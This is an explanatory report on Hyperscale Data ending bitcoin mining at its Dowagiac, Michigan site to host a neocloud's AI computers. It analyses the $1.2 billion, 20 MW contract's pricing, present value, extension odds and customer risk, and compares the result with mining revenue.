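# Hyperscale Data's Michigan site: from bitcoin mining to a $1.2 billion AI hosting contract

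## What happened at Hyperscale Data's Michigan site in September 2026?

Hyperscale Data is a small American holding company whose shares trade on the NYSE American exchange under the ticker GPUS. It owns a former factory in Dowagiac, a town in southwest Michigan, where it used to mine bitcoin. On 1 September 2026 it switched off the last mining machines there to make room for a customer that plans to install AI computers in the building.

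The contract with that customer covers 20 megawatts (MW) of computing power for ten years, and the customer may extend it twice, by five years each time. Hyperscale Data estimates that the contract will generate more than $1.2 billion in revenue if the customer uses both extensions.

### The company and the building

The company was called Ault Alliance until 10 September 2024, according to Baxtel's *Hyperscale Data*, a page in a directory of data centers. Its business is broader than the new name suggests. The filings site edgar.tools lists crane rental, hotels, commercial lending, power electronics and a social gaming platform alongside the data centers. Management plans to divest most of these operations in 2027 by splitting off a subsidiary, Ault Capital Group. Hyperscale Data (2026) reported revenue of $44.8 million for the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier.

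Another subsidiary, Alliance Cloud Services, signed the AI contract and has to carry it out. The Block's *Hyperscale Data shares hit all-time low* (2026) wrongly describes the parent company as Nasdaq-listed, while the company's own filings name NYSE American.

Hyperscale Data stopped mining at the site but kept the building, so some journalists were misleading when they wrote that it had "ditched" the site. *Hyperscale Data Ends Cryptomining Operations At Michigan Data Center* (Oladimeji, 2026) reports that the company bought the 617,000-square-foot plant, which dates from 1972, in May 2022 and is now converting it for AI. The company had at one time hired an investment bank, Northland Capital Markets, to look into "strategic alternatives" for the facility, a phrase that in company announcements often covers a possible sale, but it has since moved to expand the site. *Hyperscale Data Buys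 48.5 Acres to Expand Michigan Data Center Campus* (Oladimeji, 2026) describes a March 2026 deal for neighboring land that would take the campus from 34.5 acres to 83.

### What a miner does, and what an AI customer wants from the site

No bank or central office keeps Bitcoin's ledger, and anyone may compete to add the next batch of transactions, called a block. A competitor's computer combines the proposed block's data with an arbitrary number and runs the result through a hash, a fixed mathematical function whose output looks random. If the output falls below a threshold, the network accepts the block and the competitor collects newly issued bitcoin plus the transaction fees. If it doesn't, the computer changes the number and tries again.

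Nobody knows a better method than trying. Mining firms therefore fill buildings with machines that compute this one function, each of them trillions of times a second. Roughly every two weeks the network's software adjusts the threshold so that a new block appears about every ten minutes, however many machines have joined. The business comes down to turning electricity into bitcoin, and it needs cheap power, strong fans and a modest internet connection. (The word "miner" covers both the firm and the machine.)

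The chips in these machines can only mine bitcoin, so they can't be used for AI. Hyperscale Data intends to sell the machines from Dowagiac. The new business will reuse the building, the land and, most importantly, the electricity supply.

The new business is colocation, which means renting out powered, cooled and secured space where the customer installs its own computers. Hyperscale Data's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator on 24 June, gives the terms. The customer gets an exclusive license to use part of the building and pays a monthly fee based on how many kilowatts the company delivers. Hyperscale Data does not have to buy the AI processors, which are the expensive part of an AI data center, but its fee does not rise if the customer makes a lot of money from them.

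The customer is a California neocloud that Hyperscale Data has not named. Neoclouds are smaller and newer than big cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft. They rent out AI computing power, usually on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that most AI models run on. A neocloud buys the GPUs, finds a building with enough electricity, and sells computing time to AI developers and other businesses.

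Both sides measure the space in megawatts because power is the scarce resource. One megawatt is roughly what 800 American homes draw on average. The contract counts critical capacity, which is the power available to the customer's computers, excluding cooling and transmission losses. A site therefore needs a larger supply than its critical capacity, and the company's own numbers allow an estimate of how much larger at Dowagiac. The customer may later take a further 32 MW, if it is available, for a total of 52 MW. Hyperscale Data estimates that this would use no more than about 20% of the 340 MW it hopes eventually to have at the site. That is at most about 68 MW, or up to 1.3 MW of supply for each megawatt of critical capacity.

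At that ratio, the first 20 MW would need up to 26 MW. Oladimeji puts the site's present capacity at 30 MW, so little power would be left for mining in any case once the customer has fully moved in.

Dowagiac, south of Kalamazoo and close to the Indiana border, is an unlikely place for an AI data center, and 30 MW is small for one, but the site's power connection already exists. A new or larger connection can take years. When Hyperscale Data announced its plan to raise the site's supply to 300 MW, it expected the upgrade to take 44 months, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Hyperscale Data to scale Michigan data center to 300MW*. The 44 months would begin only when the company and the local utility signed a formal authorization, which they were still negotiating. A neocloud that wants to run GPUs this year cannot wait that long, but it can use a mining site's existing connection.

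Data Center Frontier's *Land & Expand* (2026) also describes access to power, along with customer commitments and financing, as a driver of recent deals, including one involving Hut 8, another company with roots in bitcoin mining. William Horne, Hyperscale Data's chief executive, often cites a researcher at the investment firm VanEck who said that miners with convertible sites were "sitting on a gold mine". Horne has an interest in promoting his company's shares, and the remark was about how cheaply the stock market valued such companies. It isn't evidence about the Michigan building, which still lacked most of the equipment an AI customer needs.

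### From the June talks to the shutdown

Hyperscale Data disclosed on 15 June 2026 that it was in talks about an AI contract. On 23 June, Alliance Cloud Services signed a master services agreement (MSA), the framework contract under which a site owner provides a customer with space, power and services. The parent company announced the agreement the next day.

The MSA divides the 20 MW into two phases of 10 MW each. The company aimed to deliver the first within 90 days of signing, by 21 September, and the second within 180 days, shortly before the end of the year. The customer had to pay a one-time charge of $5 million and a security deposit of $5.6 million upfront. Hyperscale Data confirmed in a 29 June release that it had received both payments, about $10.6 million in total, and promised investors monthly construction reports.

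At that stage the company expected mining and AI hosting to share the site for a while. It said in its June release that it expected to transfer power from the miners to the AI customer in steps, which fits a contract that delivers the capacity in two halves. The site had also hosted both before. In September 2025, a year before the mining stopped, Hyperscale Data (2025) announced that a Silicon Valley cloud provider's first NVIDIA GPUs were in place at Dowagiac. This provider seems to be a different firm from the Californian neocloud, because the company states in the 8-K that it has no material relationship with the customer apart from the new contract, though a small earlier arrangement might not have counted as material.

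On 15 July, Hyperscale Data expressed "a high degree of confidence" that it would sign another AI agreement, with a different customer, and promised details within weeks. Its announcement of the shutdown seven weeks later did not mention a second contract. By 14 August, the company had also sold about 685 of its own bitcoin for $43 million, mainly to pay for the work in Michigan, according to The Block's *Hyperscale Data sells 685 bitcoin for $43 million* (2026).

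In a release dated 2 September, Hyperscale Data (2026) said that it and its customer had agreed to end all mining at Dowagiac immediately. The customer had already inspected the building, though the company has not said when, and engineering design and equipment purchases were under way. Every machine was off as of 1 September. In June, the company had expected a gradual handover.

Horne said the shutdown let his team concentrate the site's "power, infrastructure and resources" on the customer. Power alone is unlikely to explain why all the miners stopped at once. At the ratio worked out above, the first phase needs about 13 MW of the site's 30, so some of the miners could have kept running until the second phase was ready. The building work seems a likelier cause. Stripping and rewiring a hall is easier when thousands of hot machines aren't running in the next one, and the customer, who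 had just toured the site, may well have said so. This is a guess, since the company lists electrical capacity, infrastructure, staff and capital together without ranking them.

It is also unclear how much choice the company had in stopping mining. The headline of its release presented the shutdown as a step in fulfilling the "requirements" of the MSA, but the text described a joint decision. According to the 8-K's summary, the contract requires the company to build, equip and commission the two phases, and the summary lists no duty to stop mining. The Block and Oladimeji both worked from the company's release, and the customer remains anonymous, so the only account of what the inspection led to is the company's.

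Mining income from Michigan ended on 1 September, but the customer's ten-year term starts, for each phase, only when the company hands over the space and the electricity. On the June timetable, the gap would have lasted less than three weeks. By 12 November, however, management was aiming to switch on the first 10 MW in December, according to NewsBTC's *Hyperscale Data Sells Remaining Bitcoin Reserve to Fund Michigan AI Buildout* (2026). That meant at least three months in which the company had no mining income from Michigan and could receive only the customer's advance payments from the new contract.

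Hyperscale Data's shares fell to a record low on the day it announced the shutdown. CoinLab's *Hyperscale warns of funding gap with $74.8M AI spending ahead* (2026) reported on 19 November that the company had acknowledged substantial doubt about its ability to stay in business in its next quarterly filing.

### Mining continues in Montana

Hyperscale Data continued some bitcoin mining in Montana. The Block reported on 2 September that the company was running about 10 MW of mining capacity there and had said in June that it was exploring a further 125 MW. The Montana operation was still running in mid-November. The 125 MW expansion is only an idea so far, and a company short of money for one construction project may not start a second.

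DBusiness' *Hyperscale's Michigan AI Data Center Launches $100B Bitcoin Treasury Strategy* described a recent and nearly opposite plan. The company would accumulate $100 million of bitcoin (the "B" in the headline is an error), partly by selling its Montana data center assets. Instead, it kept mining in Montana and sold the bitcoin. It had sold the last of the reserve, about 212 coins, by 8 November. NewsBTC adds that the company expects any bitcoin it holds in future to come mainly from mining, which now means mining in Montana because the Michigan machines are switched off.

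## How does a 20-megawatt contract add up to $1.2 billion?

Hyperscale Data has published the size of the contract, its length and an estimate of the total revenue, but not the price. An outsider has to work out the price from the total, and the result depends on assumptions that the company has not stated.

### The published terms

The $1.2 billion covers the ten-year initial term and both five-year extensions. The customer alone decides whether to extend the contract.

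In the 8-K, Hyperscale Data puts the total at "approximately" $1.2 billion, conditional on its subsidiary meeting its obligations. In its press releases, the company puts it at "in excess of $1.2 billion". The Block's *Hyperscale Data shares hit all-time low as company flips Michigan site* (2026) attributes the revenue to a "20-year term", as if the extensions were already part of the deal.

Late delivery is costly because of how the contract counts the ten years. Each phase starts earning fees when the company hands over the space and power, but both phases end on the same day. The company counts the ten years from the start of the first phase or from 23 December 2026, whichever is later, and then rounds up to the end of the month. If the first phase starts any time before the end of December 2026, the initial term ends on 31 December 2036, and two extensions would carry it to the end of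 2046. On the June timetable, the first 10 MW would have earned fees from 21 September, for about ten years and three months. A December start loses the extra three months because the end date doesn't change. A late second phase would lose revenue in the same way.

The customer's payments come in several parts:

- The one-time charge of $5 million belongs to Hyperscale Data for good, unless the company fails to substantially complete the remaining fit-out work and the customer ends the contract over it.
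- The $5.6 million security deposit shrinks by a third on each of the first three anniversaries of the second phase's target date, as long as the customer is not in default. It reaches zero in December 2029, seven years before the initial term ends.
- The customer also makes one-time payments toward the fit-out of each phase. The company has not published the amounts.
- The customer prepays part of the monthly fee.

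The company doesn't give the price per kilowatt in its press releases or in the 8-K's description of the contract. It also doesn't say there whether the price rises each year, who pays for the electricity, whether there is a minimum payment, or how the parties would set the price during an extension. The company attached the contract to the filing with some passages blacked out and the schedules removed, which US securities rules allow for certain confidential terms.

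The fee described in the 8-K depends on kilowatts delivered, not kilowatts used. This suggests that the customer pays for its capacity even when its GPUs are idle, which would work much like a minimum payment. The company also writes that it will provide its services at "the recurring service charges for each Contract Year". That wording could describe a price that changes from year to year, but it could also describe a flat one.

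### Working back to a price

Spread evenly over twenty years, $1.2 billion is $60 million a year. For 20 MW, that is $3 million per megawatt a year, or $250 per kilowatt a month. At this flat price, the initial term brings in $600 million, half of the headline value.

The contract's price is $3 million per megawatt a year, because the $1.2 billion total covers twenty years. Enki AI's *Hyperscale Data AI Compute Offtake, $1.2 B Deal With Neocloud* gives $6 million, the result of mistakenly dividing the total by the ten years of the initial term, and calls the revenue stream "stable" and "predictable". Even $3 million is high compared with a ten-year lease for a 60 MW site in Texas, which works out at about $1.7 million per megawatt a year on the terms given in Bacudo (2026), *Giga Energy signs USD $1 billion Texas data centre lease*.

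The flat price is itself an assumption. Long contracts often include an escalator, a clause that raises the price by a set percentage each year. If this contract had a 3% escalator and twenty years of payments still totaled $1.2 billion, the fee would start lower, at about $44.7 million in the first year, and rise to about $78.3 million in the twentieth. The first ten years would bring in about $512 million and the last ten about $688 million. An escalator therefore makes the same total depend more heavily on the extensions.

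The twenty-year total depends just as much on prices after 2036. A contract can fix the price of an extension in advance or leave it to the market rate at the time. Hyperscale Data needed some figure for those years to calculate the total, and it may have taken one from the contract or made its own forecast.

### What the later payments are worth today

In the headline contract value, a dollar received in 2046 counts as much as a dollar received in 2027. Investors value the earlier dollar more because they could invest it in the meantime. Discounting adjusts for this by dividing each future payment by what one dollar invested today would be worth by then.

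At a discount rate of 10% a year, the first $60 million, paid after one year, is worth about $54.5 million today. The tenth payment is worth $23 million and the twentieth only $9 million. All twenty equal payments have a present value of about $511 million, and $369 million of that comes from the first ten years. The second ten years account for half of the $1.2 billion but only slightly more than a quarter of the present value.

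| | Flat price | 3% escalator |
|---|---|---|
| Fee in year 1 | $60 million | $44.7 million |
| Fee in year 20 | $60 million | $78.3 million |
| Total, years 1–10 | $600 million | $512 million |
| Total, years 11–20 | $600 million | $688 million |
| Present value of years 1–10, at 10% | $369 million | $307 million |
| Present value of years 1–20, at 10% | $511 million | $467 million |

*These are illustrative calculations. They treat the whole $1.2 billion as annual fees for the full 20 MW, paid at the end of each year.*

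The 10% discount rate is a round number and may be too low for this company. Hyperscale Data has a class of preferred shares with a 13% dividend, which gives some idea of the return its investors have asked for. At 13%, twenty years of flat payments are worth about $421 million today, and the first ten years about $326 million.

On 14 September, Hyperscale Data (2026) announced that it would not sell the Michigan data center for less than $750 million, and that management believed its value could reach or exceed $1.25 billion. These are prices the company hopes to get for the property, and should not be confused with revenue from the contract. The 20 MW contract alone would justify a price of $750 million only if the buyer used a discount rate of about 5%, counted on both extensions and had no costs. At any ordinary discount rate, something else would have to justify most of that price, presumably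 the much larger power supply that the company hopes to bring to the site.

### The expansion and the $3 billion figure

The company's larger figure, $3.0 billion, includes the expansion option on a further 32 MW. The press releases call this "a right" to the extra capacity, but the 8-K uses the narrower term "right of first offer" and adds "if available". Under a right of first offer, an owner who decides to market some space must offer it to the holder before anyone else. The holder usually can't demand the space and usually has no price agreed in advance. Since Hyperscale Data has put a value on the expansion, the contract may well contain a price formula, but the company's description of the contract doesn't mention one.

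The deadline is also unclear. According to the 8-K, the $3.0 billion is based on the customer acting within two years of signing, or by June 2028. In a release five days later, Hyperscale Data (2026) gave the window as the first two years of the initial term, and it repeated this in September. With the first phase starting in December 2026, that would move the deadline to December 2028.

The expansion accounts for $1.8 billion of the $3.0 billion. Over twenty years that is $90 million a year, or about $2.8 million per megawatt, slightly less than the $3 million for the first 20 MW. The difference could be a volume discount, or the company may have assumed a shorter term at the same price. At $3 million per megawatt a year, 32 MW would earn $1.8 billion in eighteen years and nine months. The published totals are too rounded to show which explanation is right.

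If the customer took the extra capacity but never extended the contract, the $3.0 billion would shrink to about $1.5 billion at a flat price, or somewhat less if the expansion had to end with the original 20 MW. Delay also reduces its present value. At a 10% discount rate, twenty payments of $90 million that begin two years after the first phases are worth about $633 million today.

All of this depends on the building getting up to 68 MW of electricity, more than twice its present supply. In its September release, Hyperscale Data cautioned that its expansion plans were preliminary and that the capacity might never be available, financed or approved.

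Both headline figures were lower earlier in June, when the company was still in talks. DBusiness' *Hyperscale Data Negotiating to Bring $1B in Business to Michigan Campus* reports the company's estimates at that time as more than $1 billion for the 20 MW, about $1.5 billion for the further 32 MW, and about $2.5 billion together. Nine days after the company disclosed the talks, the estimates were $1.2 billion, $1.8 billion and $3.0 billion.

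| | 15 June | 24 June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 20 MW | $1.0 billion | $1.2 billion | +20% |
| Further 32 MW | $1.5 billion | $1.8 billion | +20% |
| All 52 MW | $2.5 billion | $3.0 billion | +20% |

The capacity and the twenty-year term had not changed, so a uniform increase of a fifth points to a change in the price or in what the company counted as revenue. The customer may have agreed to pay more in the last days of bargaining. The earlier figure was also imprecise, because the company was describing what agreements "of this nature" typically bring in, more than $1 billion, and not a negotiated price.

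Another possibility is that the second estimate included an annual price increase that the first left out. At a flat $50 million a year, the 20 MW would earn $1.0 billion over twenty years. With a 2% annual increase, they would earn $1.21 billion, and the expansion would earn $1.82 billion instead of $1.5 billion. The $1.21 billion and the combined total are just above the $1.2 billion and $3.0 billion that the company says it expects to exceed. This is weak evidence for an annual increase, since a flat price 20% higher would produce nearly the same totals. If the contract does include a 2% annual increase, the initial term would bring in about $547 million.

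### Revenue, profit and the electricity bill

The $1.2 billion is revenue, from which Hyperscale Data has to pay for staff, maintenance, insurance, property tax, building work and the interest on anything it borrows. It may also have to pay for the electricity. Whether it does is probably the most important omission from the company's public description of the contract.

If the customer ran its 20 MW at full load all year, and the site drew 26 MW to support it, the building would use about 228,000 megawatt-hours. At an illustrative 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity would cost about $16 million a year, more than a quarter of the $60 million, and nearly $320 million over twenty years.

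If the monthly fee includes electricity at a fixed price, Hyperscale Data bears the risk of rising power prices. Each additional cent per kilowatt-hour would cost it about $2.3 million a year. Many hosting contracts pass the electricity bill on to the customer at cost, which protects the owner from price rises, though the owner may still record the reimbursements as revenue. If Hyperscale Data included them in its estimate, about $320 million of the $1.2 billion would pay for electricity, and the price for the space would be closer to $2.2 million per megawatt a year than $3 million. If it left them out, the full $3 million pays for space, cooling and service, and the contract is considerably more valuable.

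The company has published a profit forecast for the whole group but not for the contract. On 4 August, Hyperscale Data (2026) predicted that the group's revenue would be between $300 million and $350 million in 2027, and that its adjusted EBITDA would be between $60 million and $80 million. Hyperscale Data (2026) reaffirmed both ranges on 23 October. EBITDA is profit before interest, tax and depreciation (the yearly charge for wear and aging of buildings and equipment), and the company's adjusted version also leaves out share-based pay and several other items. Even with costs such as depreciation left out, the group expects to keep only a little over a fifth of its revenue.

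That ratio doesn't carry over to Dowagiac, because the group also includes very different businesses, and a colocation contract may have much better margins before depreciation and interest. But those two costs are large for a business that has to rebuild a factory before it can charge for it. In June the company planned to set aside about $120 million to develop the site. If the work cost that much, recovering the money within the initial term would take $12 million a year before interest, or $6 million a year if the customer stayed for twenty years.

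## Will the customer stay for twenty years?

In its announcements of the contract, Hyperscale Data doesn't say how large the Californian neocloud is, who owns it or which AI developers rent its GPUs. Outsiders can therefore see only how much it has paid so far, which isn't enough to judge whether it can pay about $60 million a year for a decade.

By 29 June 2026, Hyperscale Data had received $10.6 million from the customer. That equals roughly nine weeks of fees for the full 20 MW at the flat price, and less than 2% of the $600 million that the initial term would bring in.

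Only the $5.6 million security deposit within that sum protects Hyperscale Data if the customer later stops paying. At first, the deposit would cover about five weeks of fees. After the reduction in December 2027, it would cover a little over three weeks, and from December 2028 it would cover less than two.

The customer will have far more at stake once its computers are installed. Cleary Gottlieb's *Financing the Data Center Boom* (2026), a law firm's overview of the market, puts the cost of an AI data center at $8 million to $14 million per megawatt without computers and $21 million to $31 million with them. The difference implies very roughly $260 million to $340 million of GPUs and servers for 20 MW. A neocloud with that much equipment on site is unlikely to abandon a working site in the first few years. But the customer has to raise the money first, and Hyperscale Data has not said whether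 it has done so.

### The other Californian company

In July, Hyperscale Data announced an imminent agreement with a California company. The June customer is also from California, but the two are almost certainly different firms. In the July release, Hyperscale Data (2026) called the company a "prospective customer", three weeks after the neocloud had signed, and Horne said the new deal would be smaller. Under the new deal, Hyperscale Data would also provide neocloud services itself, renting out computing power and not just space, a business the June customer is already in.

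Hyperscale Data does not appear to have announced a signing since, and it warned in July that it might never reach a final agreement. For now, the AI revenue expected from Michigan depends almost entirely on the unnamed neocloud.

The Fly's *Hyperscale Data unit signs pact in support of AI implementation* describes a three-year agreement, signed in 2025, with the site's earlier cloud customer for seven server cabinets of about 40 kilowatts each. That is 0.28 MW in total, about a seventieth of what the neocloud has ordered. If the earlier customer is still there when its term ends in 2028, its decision on whether to renew will be the first small test of whether AI customers stay at Dowagiac.

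### How the customer would decide in 2036

An extension option lets the customer wait until near the end of 2036 to decide whether to stay. It can then compare the price of staying with the price of similar space elsewhere plus the cost of moving. If staying is cheaper, it extends. If not, it can leave or use the threat of leaving to negotiate a lower price.

Suppose the contract fixes the extension price at $60 million a year, and that moving would cost $50 million. The $50 million is an invented figure that covers shipping and reinstalling the equipment, paying for two sites during the changeover, and losing income while the GPUs are off. Spread over a five-year extension, the move costs $10 million a year. The customer should stay unless another site charges less than $50 million a year, or $2.5 million per megawatt.

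Two deals from November 2026 fall on either side of that line. At the price of the Texas lease that Bacudo reported, 20 MW would cost about $33 million a year. The customer would save about $133 million in fees over five years, so it would leave unless moving cost more than that. Sugue (2026), in *Argentum AI signs USD $630 million Kyndryl data deal*, reports that Argentum AI, a GPU cloud provider, agreed to a $630 million deal for 10 MW over twenty years at a site run by Kyndryl, an IT services company. At that price, $3.15 million per megawatt a year, the Dowagiac customer would stay even if moving were free.

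These prices may not cover the same things. For example, Kyndryl also runs the data center's operations. The Texas site is also three times the size of the first two phases at Dowagiac, and larger sites usually cost less per megawatt. Still, prices for AI space already vary by nearly a factor of two, so a customer with a choice of sites has good reason to shop around.

With the 3% annual escalator from the earlier example, the fee would reach $60 million in the eleventh year and average about $74 million, or $3.7 million per megawatt, during the second extension. The customer would accept that only if market prices had risen too. If the contract resets the price to the market rate at each extension, the customer has little to gain by moving and is more likely to stay. Any estimate of revenue from those years then depends on a forecast of market prices in the late 2030s and the 2040s.

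A fixed price also favors the customer, which keeps its 20 MW at the old price if space becomes more expensive and leaves or demands a discount if space becomes cheaper. A discount down to the Texas price would cut a five-year extension from $300 million to about $167 million. So, with a fixed price, the $1.2 billion is close to the most that the first 20 MW can earn.

The best reason to expect an extension is the shortage of electricity. According to Cleary Gottlieb, projects completed in 2022 took five years from requesting a grid connection to starting operations, up from less than three years for those completed in 2008. The firm also cites an estimated US power shortfall of 45 gigawatts through 2028. If connections are still this slow in 2036, the customer may have no other site to move to.

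But Dowagiac's existing connection may be less of an advantage by 2036, because utilities and developers have ten years to catch up. Giga Energy, the developer of the Texas site, began construction in July 2026 and expects to open in spring 2027. It says this is less than half the time a traditional project takes.

The building will also be ten years older. Newer chips may need more power and cooling than the original systems can supply, and Cleary Gottlieb warns that tenants may move to newer, cheaper buildings instead of renewing. A colocation owner doesn't have to replace GPUs but may have to replace the equipment that powers and cools them. Hyperscale Data's description of the contract doesn't cover who would pay for such an upgrade. If the company has to pay, it may need to spend heavily to keep the customer.

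The age of the customer's GPUs also matters, because moving is easiest when they are due for replacement and the customer can install the new ones elsewhere. Cleary Gottlieb gives an average life of around seven years, though some people in the industry think it could be as short as three. With a seven-year life, GPUs installed in December 2026 would be due for replacement in December 2033. The new ones would be only three years old when the initial term ends, which would give the customer a good reason to stay. With a five-year life, replacements would fall in December 2031, 2036 and 2041, so the customer would be buying new GPUs each time it is free to leave.

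### Putting odds on the extensions

The flat price gives a simple formula for the expected revenue, meaning the average over all outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. Let *p* be the chance that the customer uses the first extension, and *q* the chance that it uses the second once it has used the first. In millions of dollars, the expected revenue is:

600 + 300*p* + 300*pq*

The 600 covers the initial contract term, which the formula treats as certain. Each extension adds five years at $60 million a year. The formula multiplies *p* by *q* for the second extension because the customer can reach it only by using the first.

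If both chances are 50%, the result is 600 + 150 + 75, or $825 million. If both are 80%, it is 600 + 240 + 192, or $1,032 million.

| Chance of each extension | Leaves after 10 years ($600 million) | Leaves after 15 years ($900 million) | Stays 20 years ($1,200 million) | Expected revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% | $825 million |
| 80% | 20% | 16% | 64% | $1,032 million |

*The chances are illustrative, not estimates. All amounts assume a flat price and are undiscounted.*

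The formula yields the full $1.2 billion only if both extensions are certain. The chance of each extension has to be above about 71% for the customer to be more likely than not to stay all twenty years.

The two extensions may not be equally likely. A customer that has extended once has shown that the site suits it, which makes a second extension more likely, but the building's greater age by 2041 counts against it. The formula also leaves out renegotiation, in which the customer stays but pays less.

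### What could end the contract before 2036

The $600 million from the initial term is not certain either, because a neocloud has to pay for its space every month while its income depends on customers who may commit for much shorter periods.

Pulse 2.0's *QumulusAI* shows how one small neocloud finances itself. In the second quarter of 2026, QumulusAI had revenue of $6.7 million and signed 21 new contracts with an expected value of $169.7 million. The contracts are take-or-pay, meaning buyers pay for the computing time whether or not they use it. Customers also increasingly pay in advance. Deferred revenue, which is money received for services not yet delivered, grew by $30.5 million in the first half of the year.

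Advance payments help a neocloud buy GPUs with less borrowing, but they leave it owing computing time to its customers, so a data center delay can quickly affect those customers too. The Dowagiac fee of $60 million a year is more than twice QumulusAI's annualized second-quarter revenue. A neocloud of that size could not afford the contract unless it grew very fast, and Hyperscale Data has not disclosed whether its customer is larger.

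Larger contracts can also be short. Compute Forecast's *Boost Run Lands $525.6 Million Cohere AI Cloud Deal* describes a five-year agreement in which Boost Run, another neocloud, provides dedicated GPUs to the AI developer Cohere. If the Dowagiac customer relied on a five-year contract that started in December 2026, it would lose that income at the end of 2031 and still have about $300 million in fees to pay. It would then have to find new users for five-year-old GPUs, and older GPUs usually rent for less once faster ones are available.

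Cleary Gottlieb says investors need to protect themselves against neoclouds with weak credit ratings, either by getting guarantees from a parent company or a big cloud provider, or by making sure the building would be easy to rent to someone else. Hyperscale Data's summary of the contract mentions no guarantee. If the customer went bankrupt, US law would generally let it reject the contract. Hyperscale Data would keep what remained of the deposit and claim the rest of its losses as an unsecured creditor.

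A small yearly risk that the customer fails adds up over a decade. Suppose the risk was 5% in each of the ten years, the customer paid nothing in the year it failed, and nobody else then rented the space. The customer would have about a 60% chance of completing the initial term, and expected revenue from that term would fall from $600 million to about $457 million. The expected total with both extensions would be about $716 million, instead of $1,032 million, if each extension had an 80% chance and there was no further risk of failure after 2036. The 5% is also illustrative, but it shows that the customer's finances could matter as much as its choices in 2036 and 2041.

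There is little history to replace these guesses. ChatGPT set off the current AI boom in late 2022, so no ten-year contract signed during it can run its full term before late 2032. Cleary Gottlieb discusses default and early termination as risks but cites no case of a neocloud defaulting on, renegotiating or renewing a lease. This is only weak evidence that defaults are rare, because the firm was writing a general overview and most of these contracts are still new.

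Hyperscale Data could also lose the contract through its own delays, since the customer may terminate over unfinished fit-out work. The Hyperscale Data filing of 24 June mentions other provisions on termination and penalties but doesn't describe them, so it is unclear whether the customer could also terminate over a missed delivery date, such as the one in September. The customer's agreement to end mining at Dowagiac suggests it still wanted the site at the start of that month.

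The owner's finances are a risk for the customer too. Quartr's *Hyperscale Data (GPUS) Q2 2026 earnings summary* reports that management was looking for new equity, debt, asset sales and strategic transactions to meet its need for cash. A neocloud with GPUs on order can't wait indefinitely for a building and may prefer an owner with the money to finish one. In the near term, the owner's need for cash seems to me a more concrete threat to the contract than a collapse in AI demand.

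### The case for lasting demand

AI developers are still signing very large contracts with neoclouds. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, signed a $45 billion agreement with the neocloud Nscale in August 2026. By October the two were in talks about another of the same size, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Anthropic and Nscale in talks for second $45bn deal*. Each is worth 75 times the initial term at Dowagiac. The deals show that a major developer is willing to rely on neoclouds for a large part of its computing, though they are not evidence that Hyperscale Data's customer has any such contract.

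The neocloud Argentum has a twenty-year deal with Kyndryl, as long as the Dowagiac contract would run with both extensions. Argentum's twenty years may also include optional extensions. If they don't, and Argentum can't leave early, it has accepted a commitment that Hyperscale Data's customer has so far avoided.

The equipment at the Kyndryl site will do inference, which means running finished AI models for users. Developers need computing power for training mainly while they are building a model, but for inference they need it as long as people use the model. Inference can also run on older GPUs and be split among many sites. That helps a small data center like Dowagiac, which could never host the largest training runs. Cleary Gottlieb reports that some investors expect demand to shift toward smaller sites near users over the next five to seven years. Dowagiac might benefit because it is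 about two hours' drive from Chicago, though most of these investors don't have rural former factories in mind.

According to Cleary Gottlieb, Morgan Stanley analysts think the common worry that more efficient chips and software will reduce the need for data centers is "overblown", and they expect other buyers to take up any spare capacity. They see a $1.1 trillion revenue opportunity for generative AI in 2028. Cheaper computing can increase total use because more applications become worth running. QumulusAI's customers would also have less reason to pay in advance if they could easily find GPUs elsewhere.

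Strong demand would protect Hyperscale Data even if this customer failed. The building would still have its power connection, and by then it would have cooling and electrical systems suitable for GPUs. Another neocloud could move in much faster than it could build a new site. Hyperscale Data would lose some months of fees and might have to accept a lower price, but it would not lose all the remaining revenue, as it did in the 5% example. If the contract allows a transfer, the existing customer could also sell its business, including the contract, to a stronger company.

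Most of this evidence concerns the next few years. Morgan Stanley's revenue figure is for 2028, eight years before the first extension would begin. Cleary Gottlieb also cites Bloomberg reporting that AI has yet to prove profitable, and notes concern that chip makers, cloud providers and AI developers are financing one another through overlapping deals. If one large buyer cut its spending, several other companies could lose income at once, and Hyperscale Data might have to look for a new customer when many other owners were too.

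Even if demand for AI computing keeps growing until 2046, the price of data center space may not keep rising. High prices encourage companies to build more data centers, and those that open in the 2030s will compete with Dowagiac for the same customers. If demand lasts, someone will probably want the 20 MW, but Hyperscale Data will collect the full $1.2 billion only if whoever uses it keeps paying about $3 million per megawatt a year.

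## Why does AI hosting pay more than bitcoin mining?

Hyperscale Data stopped a working bitcoin mining business to serve its AI customer. The AI contract is worth $3 million per megawatt a year. At late 2026 prices, a megawatt of fairly efficient mining machines earned between about $350,000 and $720,000 a year, before the electricity bill.

### How mining revenue arises

The miner that finds a block currently receives 3.125 new bitcoin (the block reward) plus transaction fees. Finding any one block is luck, but over time a miner's share of the blocks matches its share of the world's mining power.

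Miners sum up their revenue in the hashprice, which is what one unit of mining power earns in a day. The unit is one petahash per second (PH/s), or a quadrillion tries every second. CoinLab's *Bitcoin hashprice explained* gives the formula:

hashprice = (block reward + fees) × blocks per day × bitcoin price ÷ the network's total computing power

Miners earned 453.25 bitcoin, or $26.7 million at $58,918 each, from the 144 blocks (about a day's worth) up to 30 November 2026. The network was running at about 1.04 million PH/s, so each PH/s earned about $25.70 over that period. Fees made up only 0.72% of the bitcoin earned.

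Adding mining machines only raises the difficulty of finding a block, so each machine earns less. On 27 November the difficulty rose by 7.61%, which cut the bitcoin earned per petahash by 7.08%, according to BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026).

Bitcoin's software also halves the block reward every 210,000 blocks, or about every four years. The last halving, in April 2024, cut it from 6.25 bitcoin to 3.125, while miners' electricity bills stayed the same. CoinLab expects the next in April 2028. At that pace, a miner that stayed at Dowagiac until the end of 2046, when the AI contract would end if both extensions were used, would go through five halvings, and the reward would fall to about 0.1 bitcoin. Each halving cuts revenue per petahash almost in half unless the bitcoin price rises, fees grow or other miners stop mining.

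### What a megawatt of mining earns

The revenue from a megawatt also depends on the machines' efficiency, which miners measure in joules per terahash (J/TH), the energy used for a trillion tries. A lower number is better. At 20 J/TH, one megawatt runs 50 PH/s. At an illustrative hashprice of $40, that earns $2,000 a day, or $730,000 a year. Running the machines all year takes 8.76 million kilowatt-hours, which cost $438,000 at 5 cents each. That leaves $292,000 for all other expenses.

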